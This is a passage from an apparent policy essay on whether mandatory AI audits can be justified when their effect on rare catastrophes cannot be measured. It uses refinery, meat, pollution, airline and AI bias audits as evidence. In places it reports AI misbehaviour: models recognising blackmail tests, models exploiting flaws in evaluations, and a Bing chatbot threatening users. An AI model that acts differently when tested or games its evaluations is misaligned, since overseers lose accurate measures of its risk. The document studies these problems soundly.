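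Some evaluators have held back results for this reason. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying it withheld full results from tests of whether Claude Haiku 4.5 would commit blackmail and other crimes because the model showed many signs of recognising the tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue any assessment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested.

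### Incident counts that rise when safety improves

Near misses happen in real use, so counting them avoids the problem of recognition. But the number of reports depends on how many near misses occur and how many of them people report, and a law requiring incident reports is meant to change both.

Suppose AI developers have 100 near misses a year and report 20 of them. A new law makes them more careful, so they have only 50, and it also makes them report 80% of those. The regulator now receives 40 reports instead of 20. Near misses have halved, but anyone who looks only at the reports will think they have doubled. If managers later start punishing people who report problems, reports may fall back to 20 while near misses rise back to 100.

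There is good evidence that people withhold such reports. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. In its 2007 report, the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) found that the equipment that released the fuel had been involved in eight earlier incidents. BP had investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents, and three appeared in none of its databases. Just before the explosion, the refinery had warned in its own business plan that the site was "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences".

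New disclosures can also change how dangerous a system seems when the system hasn't changed. In 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". In a risk report that August, it attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests. That seems a reasonable response to new information, but a regulator comparing the two ratings could easily mistake the change for a measured rise in danger.

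An auditor can partly correct for underreporting by searching a sample of a company's logs herself. If she finds 30 near misses and the company had reported 24 of them, it reports about 80%, so 40 reports would suggest about 50 near misses. This works only if the logs record near misses and the ones she finds are typical of the rest.

### The Texas City refinery

The Texas City disaster also shows how an accurate measure can mislead. BP judged safety at the refinery largely by its rate of personal injuries, which includes accidents such as falls. The rate was very low, and in July 2004 the refinery's managers told a visiting senior executive that it was their "best ever". According to EHS Today's *CSB Critical Lessons from 2005 BP Texas City Refinery Explosion Ignored*, contract workers had just come back from a lunch celebrating their injury record when the refinery exploded.

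Other figures had been getting worse. The CSB reports that hazardous material escaped from the refinery's equipment 399 times in 2002 and 607 times in 2004. Better reporting might account for some of the increase, but the equipment was also out of service for repairs more often, and by the end of 2004 managers had completed only a third of the actions that followed from investigations of serious process incidents. BP tracked the escapes but did not use the figures to manage the refinery. Its senior executives decided against intervening further at Texas City because the injury rate had improved.

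The injury rate could be accurate and still be a poor measure of explosion risk, because injuries and explosions have different causes. Workers avoid falls by wearing harnesses and watching where they step. The explosion happened because operators overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while faulty instruments gave them false readings. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, the liquid was 158 feet high, but the control system showed 7.9 feet.

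The regulator relied on the same proxy as the company. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety in the United States, concentrated its inspections on sites with many injuries, and the CSB thinks this drew attention away from rarer catastrophes. After the explosion, OSHA found 301 violations of the most serious kind at the refinery.

People continued to make the mistake of judging safety by injury rates after the Texas City disaster. In Safety+Health's *A 'significant and disturbing trend'*, a refining industry spokesperson defended the industry's record by citing its 2008 rate of 1.1 injuries per 100 workers, compared with 5 in manufacturing overall. A retired CSB investigator replied that Texas City had also had a very low injury rate.

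AI companies could easily repeat this mistake. Offensive answers are common enough to count, but their rate may be as weakly related to the risk of an engineered epidemic as the rate of falls is to the risk of an explosion. A company that halved its model's offensive answers might therefore seem to have made the model much safer while barely changing the risk of an epidemic.

### How far better measurement could reach

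Optimists can reply that the science of testing AI is young and that measures improve, as the refining industry's did. CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* describes a standard that the industry adopted in 2010, after the CSB had asked for one. The standard divides indicators into four tiers, two suitable for public reporting and two for use inside each plant. They include lagging indicators, which record failures such as leaks, and leading indicators, which record whether precautions are in place, such as on-time inspections. Regulators could ask AI developers for similar indicators, such as how often an agent exceeds its permissions, or how often a second safeguard stops an attack that got past the first.

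Better methods also make test scores more accurate. OpenAI's playbook asks evaluators to check for problems that can distort a result, such as models that exploit flaws in the test and questions with no correct answer. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours when its reviewers discounted successes that came from exploiting flaws. But the playbook leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misalignment, where a model's recognition of a test would distort the results most.

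Watching models in real use avoids some of that damage. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, recommends sampling a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* contrasts this advice with the objection of Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the research group Transluce, that such samples don't reveal new problems before they happen. That may be acceptable for frequent problems, since a company can fix them after the first few cases.

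Intermediate measures would help most with events frequent enough to compare. If each unaudited firm had five near misses a year and audits halved that, a study with five firms in each group would need about two years instead of 940, provided that both groups reported near misses equally fully. The study could show that audits reduce near misses, but not how much that reduces catastrophes. To learn that, researchers would have to check whether firms with fewer near misses also had fewer catastrophes, which is difficult because catastrophes are so rare.

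Engineers sometimes estimate the risk of a disaster without waiting for one, by measuring each step that leads to it separately. Suppose a catastrophe requires three safeguards to fail at once. Testers can show that each safeguard fails less than 1% of the time by running 300 trials of it without a failure. If the safeguards fail independently, the chance that all three fail together is then less than one in a million, which testers have shown with 900 trials instead of three million.

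Safeguards often fail together. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program, so that one version could still work where another failed. Reliability improved much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently, partly because some inputs are hard for every version. In the example, if the other two safeguards also fail in a tenth of the cases that defeat the first, the chance of a catastrophe could be as high as one in a thousand. A prompt that fools a model could well fool a filter built from a similar model. Testers could try to measure directly how often all three safeguards fail together, but that would again require three million trials.

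People also can't break a disaster into steps until they have thought of it. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that rules based on managing known risks cannot prevent harms that nobody can foresee. It favors a legal approach that relies on insurance and on redress after the harm. That might work for harms small enough to compensate. But to set a premium for a catastrophe, an insurer would need some idea of how often to expect one, and it has no better way of finding out than the regulator does.

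## What follows for the value of a procedure when its results cannot be measured

Nobody alive today is likely to see a measurement of how far audits reduce catastrophes, yet many people are convinced that governments should require them. This makes it tempting to argue as follows:

1. Nobody can measure whether audits prevent catastrophes.
2. Governments still have good reason to require audits.
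3. So the value of audits does not lie in the catastrophes they prevent.

If this argument worked, it would refute the instrumental view before anyone had explained what else audits are good for.

### Why the argument fails

The conclusion follows only if a result must be measurable to give us a reason to act. But people often act for the sake of results they can't measure. An archive that has never had a fire might keep copies of its records in another town in case its building burns down. Its own history will probably never show how much the copies saved. The archivists still have a good reason to make them, because they know that fire destroys paper and that one fire is unlikely to reach both towns. We wouldn't infer from the lack of a measurement that the copies are valuable for their own sake.

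Audits also work through known mechanisms, such as finding flaws and deterring carelessness. Researchers can study each mechanism, but they can't measure how many of the flaws would otherwise have led to a catastrophe, so any estimate of the benefit depends partly on judgement. This makes the estimate less secure, but it can still be good enough to act on.

Another mistake in the argument is to equate what makes a thing valuable with how we find out that it is valuable. Langton gives the example of penicillin, which was useful long before anyone knew it was.

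Defenders of the procedural view should be especially wary of the missing premise, because an opponent who thinks only results matter can accept it too and conclude that governments have no reason to require audits.

A more careful version of the argument relies on a gap in confidence that safety alone can explain. Someone might be 90% sure that a government should require an audit of a dangerous model, but only 50% sure that the audit would prevent any harm. The extra confidence doesn't need another source, because a 50% chance of preventing a catastrophe is already an excellent reason for an audit. An archivist can likewise be certain that she should copy the records while thinking a fire unlikely. If someone stayed 90% sure after learning that the audit would almost certainly prevent nothing, they would probably have a reason that isn't about harm. The removal test identifies such reasons,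 and it would work equally well if catastrophes were easy to count.

None of this refutes the procedural view, because its best arguments are about what a company owes to the people it puts at risk and don't depend on a lack of evidence about results.

### An unmeasured risk is still a risk

Rawls distinguishes imperfect procedures, such as trials, from pure ones, such as fair bets. An audit might seem to become a pure procedure once nobody can check its results, which would be another reason to draw the same tempting conclusion.

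However, a procedure is pure only if no independent standard for the right result exists, not merely if nobody can apply one. If a fire destroys all the evidence in a murder case, the defendant still either committed the murder or didn't. Similarly, a model has some chance of helping to cause an epidemic, even if nobody can estimate it.

If we treated audits as pure procedures, a model would count as safe just because the auditors had followed the rules when they cleared it. If it then caused a disaster, that would be no reason to think they had been wrong, which is absurd. People who say "it passed, so it's safe" come close to treating audits this way.

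Perhaps only a fair procedure can settle how much risk people should accept. An audit would not be that procedure, because the auditor estimates the risk, and a legislature or another public body has to decide whether to allow it.

So an audit remains an imperfect procedure, and a method that estimated the danger more accurately would be better in that respect. But being unable to measure the results changes how to tell which method is better and what a government can sensibly require in the meantime.

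### Ouchi's grid

Managers faced a similar problem long before AI regulators did. Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, begins from the observation that a manager can monitor essentially two things, what people do and what comes of it. Monitoring what they do helps only if the manager understands how their actions produce the result. This gives four cases:

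| | Process well understood | Process poorly understood |
|---|---|---|
| **Results measurable** | Monitor actions or results (the Apollo moon programme) | Monitor results (a fashion boutique) |
| **Results not measurable** | Monitor actions (a tin-can factory) | Rely on ritual and shared values (a research laboratory) |

In Ouchi's example of a tin-can factory, good cans will come out if everyone follows the right steps, so nobody needs to inspect the cans. Nobody can write rules for choosing dresses that will sell, but a boutique's owner can count sales and markdowns. Apollo's managers could specify every step and also see whether the capsule came back. Ouchi thinks they would monitor the steps anyway, because a single failure would do too much harm. In a research laboratory, nobody knows which rules would produce a discovery, and it may take fifty years to learn whether a discovery was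 valuable. The laboratory therefore hires people whose long training has given them the right values, and encourages ceremonies such as conferences and publication in learned journals.

Different parts of an AI audit belong in different places on this grid. A developer can measure how often a safeguard blocks a set of attacks without fully understanding why some of them succeed, so this part resembles the boutique. Protecting a model from thieves is more like making tin cans. A theft may go unnoticed, but security engineers know a good deal about which precautions work, and an auditor can check that they are in place. The risk that an advanced model will act against its developer's intentions and cause a catastrophe belongs with the research laboratory, because nobody can measure the result in time or say which steps would reliably prevent such a catastrophe. For this risk, Ouchi's framework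 predicts what the sceptics fear, that control will consist largely of ritual.

Ouchi views ritual more favourably than the sceptics do, because he thinks ceremonies can remind people what they are trying to achieve even when they can't tell whether they are achieving it. He also warns that in that situation, a control system based on precise measurement will tend to reward a narrow range of harmful behaviour. An AI company that rewarded its staff for a safety score could do worse than one that hired conscientious people and let them argue.

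But Ouchi argues that people can tolerate great uncertainty about performance only if their goals hardly differ, because they must either trust one another or monitor one another closely. Scientists and managers in a laboratory may want much the same thing, but an AI developer profits from releasing a model while other people bear much of the risk. By Ouchi's reasoning, then, the public shouldn't settle for ritual and needs some way to monitor the developer, which means learning more about how failures happen or finding better measures.

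Pressure to prove that a model is safe may produce more measurements without improving them. *Organizational Control: Two Functions*, Ouchi's earlier paper with Maguire, studied employees at five levels of hierarchy and found that managers measure results when they need to provide legitimate evidence of performance. If AI developers behave the same way, they will produce safety scores when somebody demands proof, whether or not the scores have much to do with the risk of catastrophe.

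### When regulators require planning

Governments have even less control over a company than its own managers do. Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) compares three kinds of requirement that regulators can impose. A regulator can specify the equipment or methods a company uses, which works best when companies are similar and their technology is stable. It can specify a result, which works when it can easily measure the result or something that closely tracks it. If neither condition holds, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for "management-based regulation", which requires the company to identify its own hazards, plan how to control them and usually keep records that others can inspect.

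American meat inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which doesn't reveal microbes. Laboratory tests do, but meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results arrive. In 1996, the Department of Agriculture began requiring each plant to work out where contamination could occur, set limits at those points and monitor them. Chemical plants have to follow similar rules. They are a closer parallel to AI because no laboratory test can show that a plant handles its chemicals safely, and the accidents the rules are meant to prevent are already rare.

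Frontier AI seems to meet both conditions for this kind of rule, because its worst results are hard to measure and the technology varies and changes quickly. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, recommend management-based regulation for AI largely because it is so varied. They make an exception for narrow tools such as AI-assisted braking systems, which can take the same test as any other brakes. A general-purpose model has so many uses that performance tests are much harder to apply.

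Laws of this kind can backfire if they only make companies carry out their own plans. Coglianese and Lazer give an example of a company that sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a way to gain $1 million. It expects to gain $100,000 on average, so it will plan if planning costs less than that. But if there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal something that benefits only the public, and the regulator will then force the company to spend $2 million on it, the company expects to lose $100,000 and would rather not plan. An AI law that only required developers to follow the safety policies they chose to write would similarly favour developers who wrote vague policies or none. To avoid this, the law also has to require a policy and say what it must cover.

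Coglianese and Lazer also point out that a government that can't measure results may struggle to recognise good management. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors at every meat plant, but they could judge only whether a plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was well designed. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations at 44, and nearly all of those had an incomplete analysis of the hazards. An AI auditor could likewise confirm that a developer had run every test it promised without knowing whether they were the right tests.

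If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the government also has to determine whether the developer complied and, if not, whether the auditor should have noticed.

The meat regulators could at least measure how common salmonella was before and after their rules. It became about 10% to 60% less common, depending on the product, although Coglianese and Lazer caution that these figures don't control for other causes. An AI regulator can't make this comparison for catastrophes, because there are none to sample. Even for pollution, which is far easier to measure, Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, doubted that management-based strategies would produce results reliable enough to make them society's main approach. Requiring good management may therefore be the best option available for AI and still not be a very good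 one.

When a government makes companies disclose information so that the public can deliberate, Coglianese and Lazer count disclosure as a goal of the regulation rather than a strategy for achieving some other goal. People can often check whether a company has met that goal. They can see whether it published its reasons for releasing a model and whether an auditor found those reasons honest. Someone who requires audits for the sake of answerability can therefore observe much of what they want from the audit, while someone who requires them to prevent catastrophes can't. This makes a duty to be answerable easier to enforce, but it doesn't show how much answerability is worth.

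### What outcome-based rules would need

An outcome-based rule sets a result and lets companies choose how to achieve it. This is attractive for AI because companies know more about their own systems than regulators do, but someone still has to check whether they have achieved the result.

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed "regulatory markets", in which AI companies would have to buy oversight from private regulators. The government would license these regulators and set the results they must achieve, and the regulators would compete to find better ways of achieving them. For frequent harms such as fraud, the government could compare the records of each regulator's clients and withdraw licences from the regulators whose clients did worst.

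For catastrophes, the comparison would reveal very little. Suppose the government permits one disaster per 1,000 firm-years, and a private regulator has five clients who each run ten times that risk. The regulator would have about a 78% chance of going five years without a disaster. If nearly every regulator has a clean record, companies may choose the cheapest or most lenient one. To prevent that, the government would have to examine how the private regulators work, and would end up enforcing a process-based rule on the regulators themselves.

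Liability makes a company pay for the harm it has caused. A court needs to establish that the company is responsible and how much damage was done, but not how often such disasters happen. Liability therefore needs much less measurement than a limit on the rate of disasters, but the measurement comes after the harm. Liability also needs a defendant who can pay. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and its developer could pay at most $50 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $50 million. A safeguard that removed the danger for $200 million would be well worth its cost to society, but not to the developer. Coglianese and Lazer note that liability alone is sometimes inadequate even for pollution.

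Some people want an agency to approve AI models before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain that such a system combines compulsory tests with a veto, which gives companies a reason to test more than they otherwise would. It works for medicines partly because regulators know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and have well-established ways to measure the risk. Frontier AI fits this system poorly because people can't list all the harms or assign probabilities to them, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. In an earlier draft, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024) suggests that thinking up possible disasters may then matter at least as much as estimating how likely they are. Red-teamers already do something like this.

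A process-based rule needs less measurement than any of these, but it needs some. The regulator must be able to check whether the company took the required steps, and must have reason to believe that the steps reduce harm. Very specific steps are easier to check, but *From Principles to Rules* warns that they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. It recommends that regulators of frontier AI start with broad principles, oversee companies closely and make the rules more specific over time.

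Governments can combine these approaches. Carpenter and Ezell note that approval systems often operate alongside liability. An audit could make liability work better by leaving a record for the court. Without a duty to keep records, companies may prefer to have none. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice that warns companies about engineers who report a design flaw by email, because an opposing lawyer could use the message in court.

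### How much evidence a mandate needs

Some people think that governments should wait for better evidence before they regulate AI. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in California in 2024, he said the state's approach had to be based on "empirical evidence and science". In an article that year, Bommasani and sixteen other researchers argued that the risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers pursue "highly committal" policies. Their caution is reasonable, because a ban or strict limit can deprive people of useful technology and may be hard to undo if the danger turns out to be imaginary.

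In reply, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. They accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to delay a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason not to delay process rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such process measures, including independent risk assessments and incident reports.

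They also argue that evidence accumulates unevenly while governments wait. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. Researchers tend to study what is easy to measure, so a government that acts only on existing evidence will neglect harms that are hard to study. A good record can also mislead people. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the tenth ended in disaster.

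This is a strong argument for requiring companies to register their models and report incidents. Casper and colleagues say the main drawback of registration is that some companies will do unnecessary paperwork, which seems a minor burden. The case for compulsory audits is less clear. An audit costs more than filling in a form, and it can give false assurance, which endangers the public. Casper and colleagues answer the complaint about burdens on companies by saying that leading developers have already promised to carry out risk assessments, but this doesn't address false assurance.

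Their argument is also instrumental, since it values process rules for the evidence they produce. It wouldn't justify a recurring audit if nobody learned anything from its reports.

The two sides may disagree less than their slogans suggest. As Casper and colleagues acknowledge, Bommasani's group also called for red-teaming and incident reporting, but did not say what regulators should do about them. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether governments should require these practices now.

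The American Enterprise Institute raises a different objection in *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024), a post about its doubts that unforeseeable risks can be managed. The post argues that people can manage a risk only if they can define the harm, detect it and design something that prevents or reduces it at a reasonable cost. A flawless audit of a company's risk register could therefore still miss the danger that matters.

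AEI is right about risk registers, but its objection has less force against red-teaming. By definition, nobody can manage an unknown risk, but people can search for unknown risks and sometimes find them, as OpenAI's red-teamers did when GPT-4o imitated its users' voices.

AEI leaves room for governments to intervene before they have proof. When nobody knows the probabilities, it says, somebody has to compare the worst outcome of releasing the technology with the worst outcome of withholding it, including the lost benefits. Governments should intervene, in its view, when "waiting and learning" is no longer prudent. Process rules could help people recognise that point, because a government that receives no incident reports will learn little by waiting. A defender of compulsory incident reporting can therefore accept most of what AEI says about uncertainty.

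### Four cases

Suppose that a law already requires an audit. The audit may or may not prevent harm, and people may or may not be able to measure whether it does. The three views would reach roughly these verdicts on keeping it:

| | Instrumental view | Procedural view | Sceptical view |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Effective, measurable** | Keep it if the benefit exceeds the cost | Keep it | Keep it, but watch for companies gaming the measure |
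| **Ineffective, measurable** | Drop it | Keep it only if it still gives the public an honest account | Drop it |
| **Effective, not measurable** | Keep it if there is good reason to expect a benefit | Keep it | Suspect a ritual, and perhaps wrongly drop it |
| **Ineffective, not measurable** | Perhaps wrongly keep it | Perhaps keep it, wrongly if the auditors are incompetent | Drop it |

If audits of AI agents halve the number of records the agents wrongly delete, and cost less than the deletions did, everyone can support them.

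The instrumental and procedural views differ most clearly when people have measured an audit's effect on safety and found none, but the reason for that matters. If the developers were already so careful that the auditors had nothing to add, someone who holds the instrumental view would stop paying for the audit, provided the developers would stay careful without it. On the procedural view, the audit could still be worth keeping, because it gives the public a competent outsider's account of a risk they have to live with. But if the audit has no effect because the auditors can't recognise a dangerous flaw, their account is worthless, and defenders of both views should want to replace or abolish the audit.

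When nobody can measure the effect, a regulator can't tell an effective audit from an ineffective one by looking at results. It has to make a single decision that covers both possibilities. Suppose an effective audit would prevent an expected loss of 10 and an ineffective one would cause a loss of 4 through false assurance. The audit costs 1 either way. (These figures are invented.) If q is the probability that the audit is effective, it is worth keeping when

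10q − 4(1 − q) > 1

which means that q must be above about 36%. Without the danger of false assurance, 10% would be enough. So a sceptic and a supporter of audits can agree completely about what makes audits valuable and still disagree about keeping this one, because they differ over how likely it is to work or how much harm a useless audit does.

The procedural view can also change the decision. Suppose that being answerable to the public is worth another 2, but only if the audit is competent, and that incompetence is the only reason this audit might be ineffective. The required probability then falls to about 31%. If the regulator thinks the audit has a one in three chance of being effective, the audit is justified only if the extra 2 is counted. If the regulator could measure the effect, it would know whether the audit was effective, and the extra 2 would not change its decision in this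 example. Procedural reasons can therefore matter more to a decision when nobody can measure the results, even though being answerable is worth the same as before. Some defenders of the procedural view would refuse to put a number on what a company owes people, but they would still have to say how likely an audit must be to mislead the public before they would give it up.

A regulator can improve its estimate of q without waiting for a disaster. It could plant 20 known flaws in test models and see how many the auditors find. If they find 12, that is some evidence that they can do the job, and if they find one, the regulator has good reason to replace them. The test would be imperfect because it would include only flaws that somebody had already thought of.

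## Evidence that audits and inspections change what companies do

Workplace injuries are common enough for researchers to measure whether inspections reduce them, but a fair comparison is hard to make. Inspectors usually go where they expect problems, so the sites they visit may have more injuries than other sites even if the visits help. If they pick sites that have just had an unusually bad year, injuries will probably fall afterwards even without an inspection. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that ordinary comparisons of inspected and uninspected sites can be highly inaccurate, even after statistical adjustment.

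### Workplace inspections in California

California's workplace safety agency picks some of the firms it inspects at random, which removes much of this problem. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible for a random inspection but did not get one. All were single-site firms in high-injury industries, and the data covered 1996 to 2006.

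Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms compared with the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Both estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals, which appear to be on a logarithmic scale, correspond to a fall of roughly 2% to 16% in injuries and 8% to 40% in their cost. Levine and colleagues found no evidence that inspections reduced employment or sales, or put firms out of business.

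The US Department of Labor's review of *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* rates the paper's causal evidence as moderate. The inspecting agency had chosen firms at random, but the researchers didn't have the list it chose them from. They had to match each inspected firm with a similar uninspected one, and the agency might have picked some of those uninspected firms but never visited them. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes a large error less likely.

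The comparison may also miss part of the benefit. The uninspected firms knew they could be inspected too, and may have taken more care as a result. Such deterrence would reduce injuries in both groups, so it wouldn't appear in the difference between them.

These inspectors were government officials who could penalise firms. Most outside examiners of AI models have no such power, and some depend on the developer for income. The best evidence on auditors in that position comes from an experiment with factories in India.

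### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits three times, measures what the plant releases into the air and water, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. The scheme had several safeguards like those people now propose for AI. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports. However, the plants chose and paid their own auditors.

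*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that this system produced unreliable information. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. Taking and analysing all the required samples at a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not taking them all.

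Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Of the 473 plants in the experiment, about half, chosen at random, carried on as before. For the rest, they changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
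- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also checked plants under the old system, so Duflo and colleagues could compare those auditors' reports with actual emissions. The auditors had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, a harmful form of air pollution, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors had put 73% of their readings in a narrow band just below the limit, where the engineers found only 19% of theirs.

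Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits under the old system and about 5% under the new one. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more honestly at the plants that hadn't chosen or paid them. The improvement therefore wasn't just a result of better auditors moving to the new system.

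Plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. A few very dirty plants account for part of this difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when Duflo and colleagues cap the most extreme readings. Water pollution fell clearly, but the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

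The dirtiest plants improved most, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. This fits how the regulator punished plants. When its own inspectors found pollution just above the limit, it rarely threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity, but it did so over 70% of the time when they found more than ten times the limit. An honest audit was therefore unlikely to lead to a severe penalty for a plant slightly over the limit.

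Because Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, they can't say how much each one contributed. The pollution reported by auditors jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests the bonus helped, though the researchers had not randomised its timing. They also expect some of the changes to fail on their own. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business, even with engineers checking some of the work. If somebody else chose the auditors but the fee didn't cover the cost of sampling, the auditors would still have a reason to invent readings.

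The experiment compared two kinds of audit, so it can't show whether the old kind was better than nothing. The regulator considered the old reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality. The people who received the reports didn't believe them, so the reports probably gave little false assurance. The procedural view gives no reason to keep them either, since a plant that buys a false report has not accounted to anyone for its conduct.

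### When more inspections achieved little

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) tested more frequent inspections in the same state by doubling the rate at which government inspectors visited a randomly chosen group of plants. The extra visits raised compliance only slightly. J-PAL's summary of the paper gives the sample as 960 plants.

According to a working-paper version of *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, plants in the group were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected, and more than twice as likely to be cited for breaking the rules. But the regulator became no better at finding extreme polluters, the plants that released at least several times the legal limit. The programme would have looked like a success if judged only by the steps it required, and a regulator that judged AI audits by counting them, or the problems auditors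 wrote up, could make the same mistake.

Duflo and colleagues suspect that the extra visits achieved little because the experiment sent inspectors to plants at random. When inspectors chose which plants to visit, they concentrated on those they expected to be dirtiest. Duflo and colleagues estimate that half the plants received less than one visit a year, while the plants inspectors most suspected might receive ten. In their simulations, visits that the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits, even though it had poor information about which plants were dirty.

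Random selection therefore sends inspectors to many places where they have little to find, although it allowed a fair comparison in California and makes visits hard to predict. An AI regulator with a limited budget could reasonably choose most of its audits based on suspicion and the rest at random, to learn whether its suspicions are accurate.

### Airline safety audits

Airline safety audits are a closer comparison to AI audits in one respect, because they are meant to prevent harm that is rare and severe. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, runs the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA). Auditors check how an airline manages its flights, maintenance and training against a common standard, and airlines that meet it join a public registry. IATA regularly reports that airlines on the registry have fewer accidents per flight than those off it.

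This is weaker evidence than the Indian experiment because airlines weren't randomly assigned to the audit. IATA requires the audit for membership, and airlines that want to join may already have newer aircraft, more money and stricter national regulators than those that don't.

Invented figures show how misleading this could be. Suppose that airlines from strictly regulated countries have one accident per million flights, that airlines from elsewhere have three, and that the audit changes neither rate. If strictly regulated airlines make 80% of the flights on the registry but only 30% of the flights off it, there will be 1.4 accidents per million flights on the registry and 2.4 off it. The audited airlines will look about 40% safer even though the audit prevented no accidents.

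An audit like that could still help people choose between airlines. If unsafe airlines can't pass, a traveller or an insurer can use the registry to avoid them, even if no airline has ever changed its behaviour to get onto it. But that wouldn't show that audits make airlines safer, and IATA has an obvious interest in the conclusion that they do. A registry of audited AI developers would raise the same difficulty, since the developers that volunteered would probably be the more careful ones.

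### Early audits of AI products

The best-known early success for AI audits involved software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published a test of products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, all of which made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. All three companies released new versions within months. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), the companies' errors had fallen, most of all for darker-skinned women. Amazon and Kairos, which the first test hadn't covered, did considerably worse than those three.

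The auditors had no power to order a change, and the companies hadn't hired them. But they had found an embarrassing fault that they could easily measure and remeasure, and they had published the companies' names. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is only suggestive, because the auditors didn't choose their first three targets at random. The three companies also knew what kind of test to expect, so their scores may have improved more than their products did in ordinary use.

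In 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which requires employers that screen applicants with certain automated tools to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias and to publish a summary. Student investigators searched the websites of several hundred employers for these audits and found that only a small minority had posted one (Wright et al., *Null Compliance*, 2024).

Wright and colleagues couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law. The law covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with no audit on its website might use no such tool, might have decided that its tool doesn't count, or might be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because a missing audit doesn't establish a violation. The law also doesn't stop employers from using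 a tool that scores badly. So the study is good evidence that a badly drafted duty can produce few audits, but it provides little evidence of what audits achieve when they take place.

### What AI developers do with outsiders' findings

Some developers have fixed problems that government testers found. The UK AI Security Institute wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the science was too young for independent tests to certify a model as safe, but that developers could use feedback about specific attacks to strengthen their safeguards. In September 2025, both Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they had used such feedback this way after tests by the institute and its American counterpart. Anthropic said that one attack had led it to restructure its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack.

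These are the companies' own accounts, and a company is more likely to publicise a problem it fixed than one it ignored. Learning what usually happens requires starting from the findings and looking for the responses, as Stephen Casper and three co-authors did in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026).

The researchers collected 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. Many of these were not about a fault that a particular company could fix, so the researchers narrowed them down to 211 adverse findings about identifiable models or developers, each of which might be a credible hazard under developers' own safety policies. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

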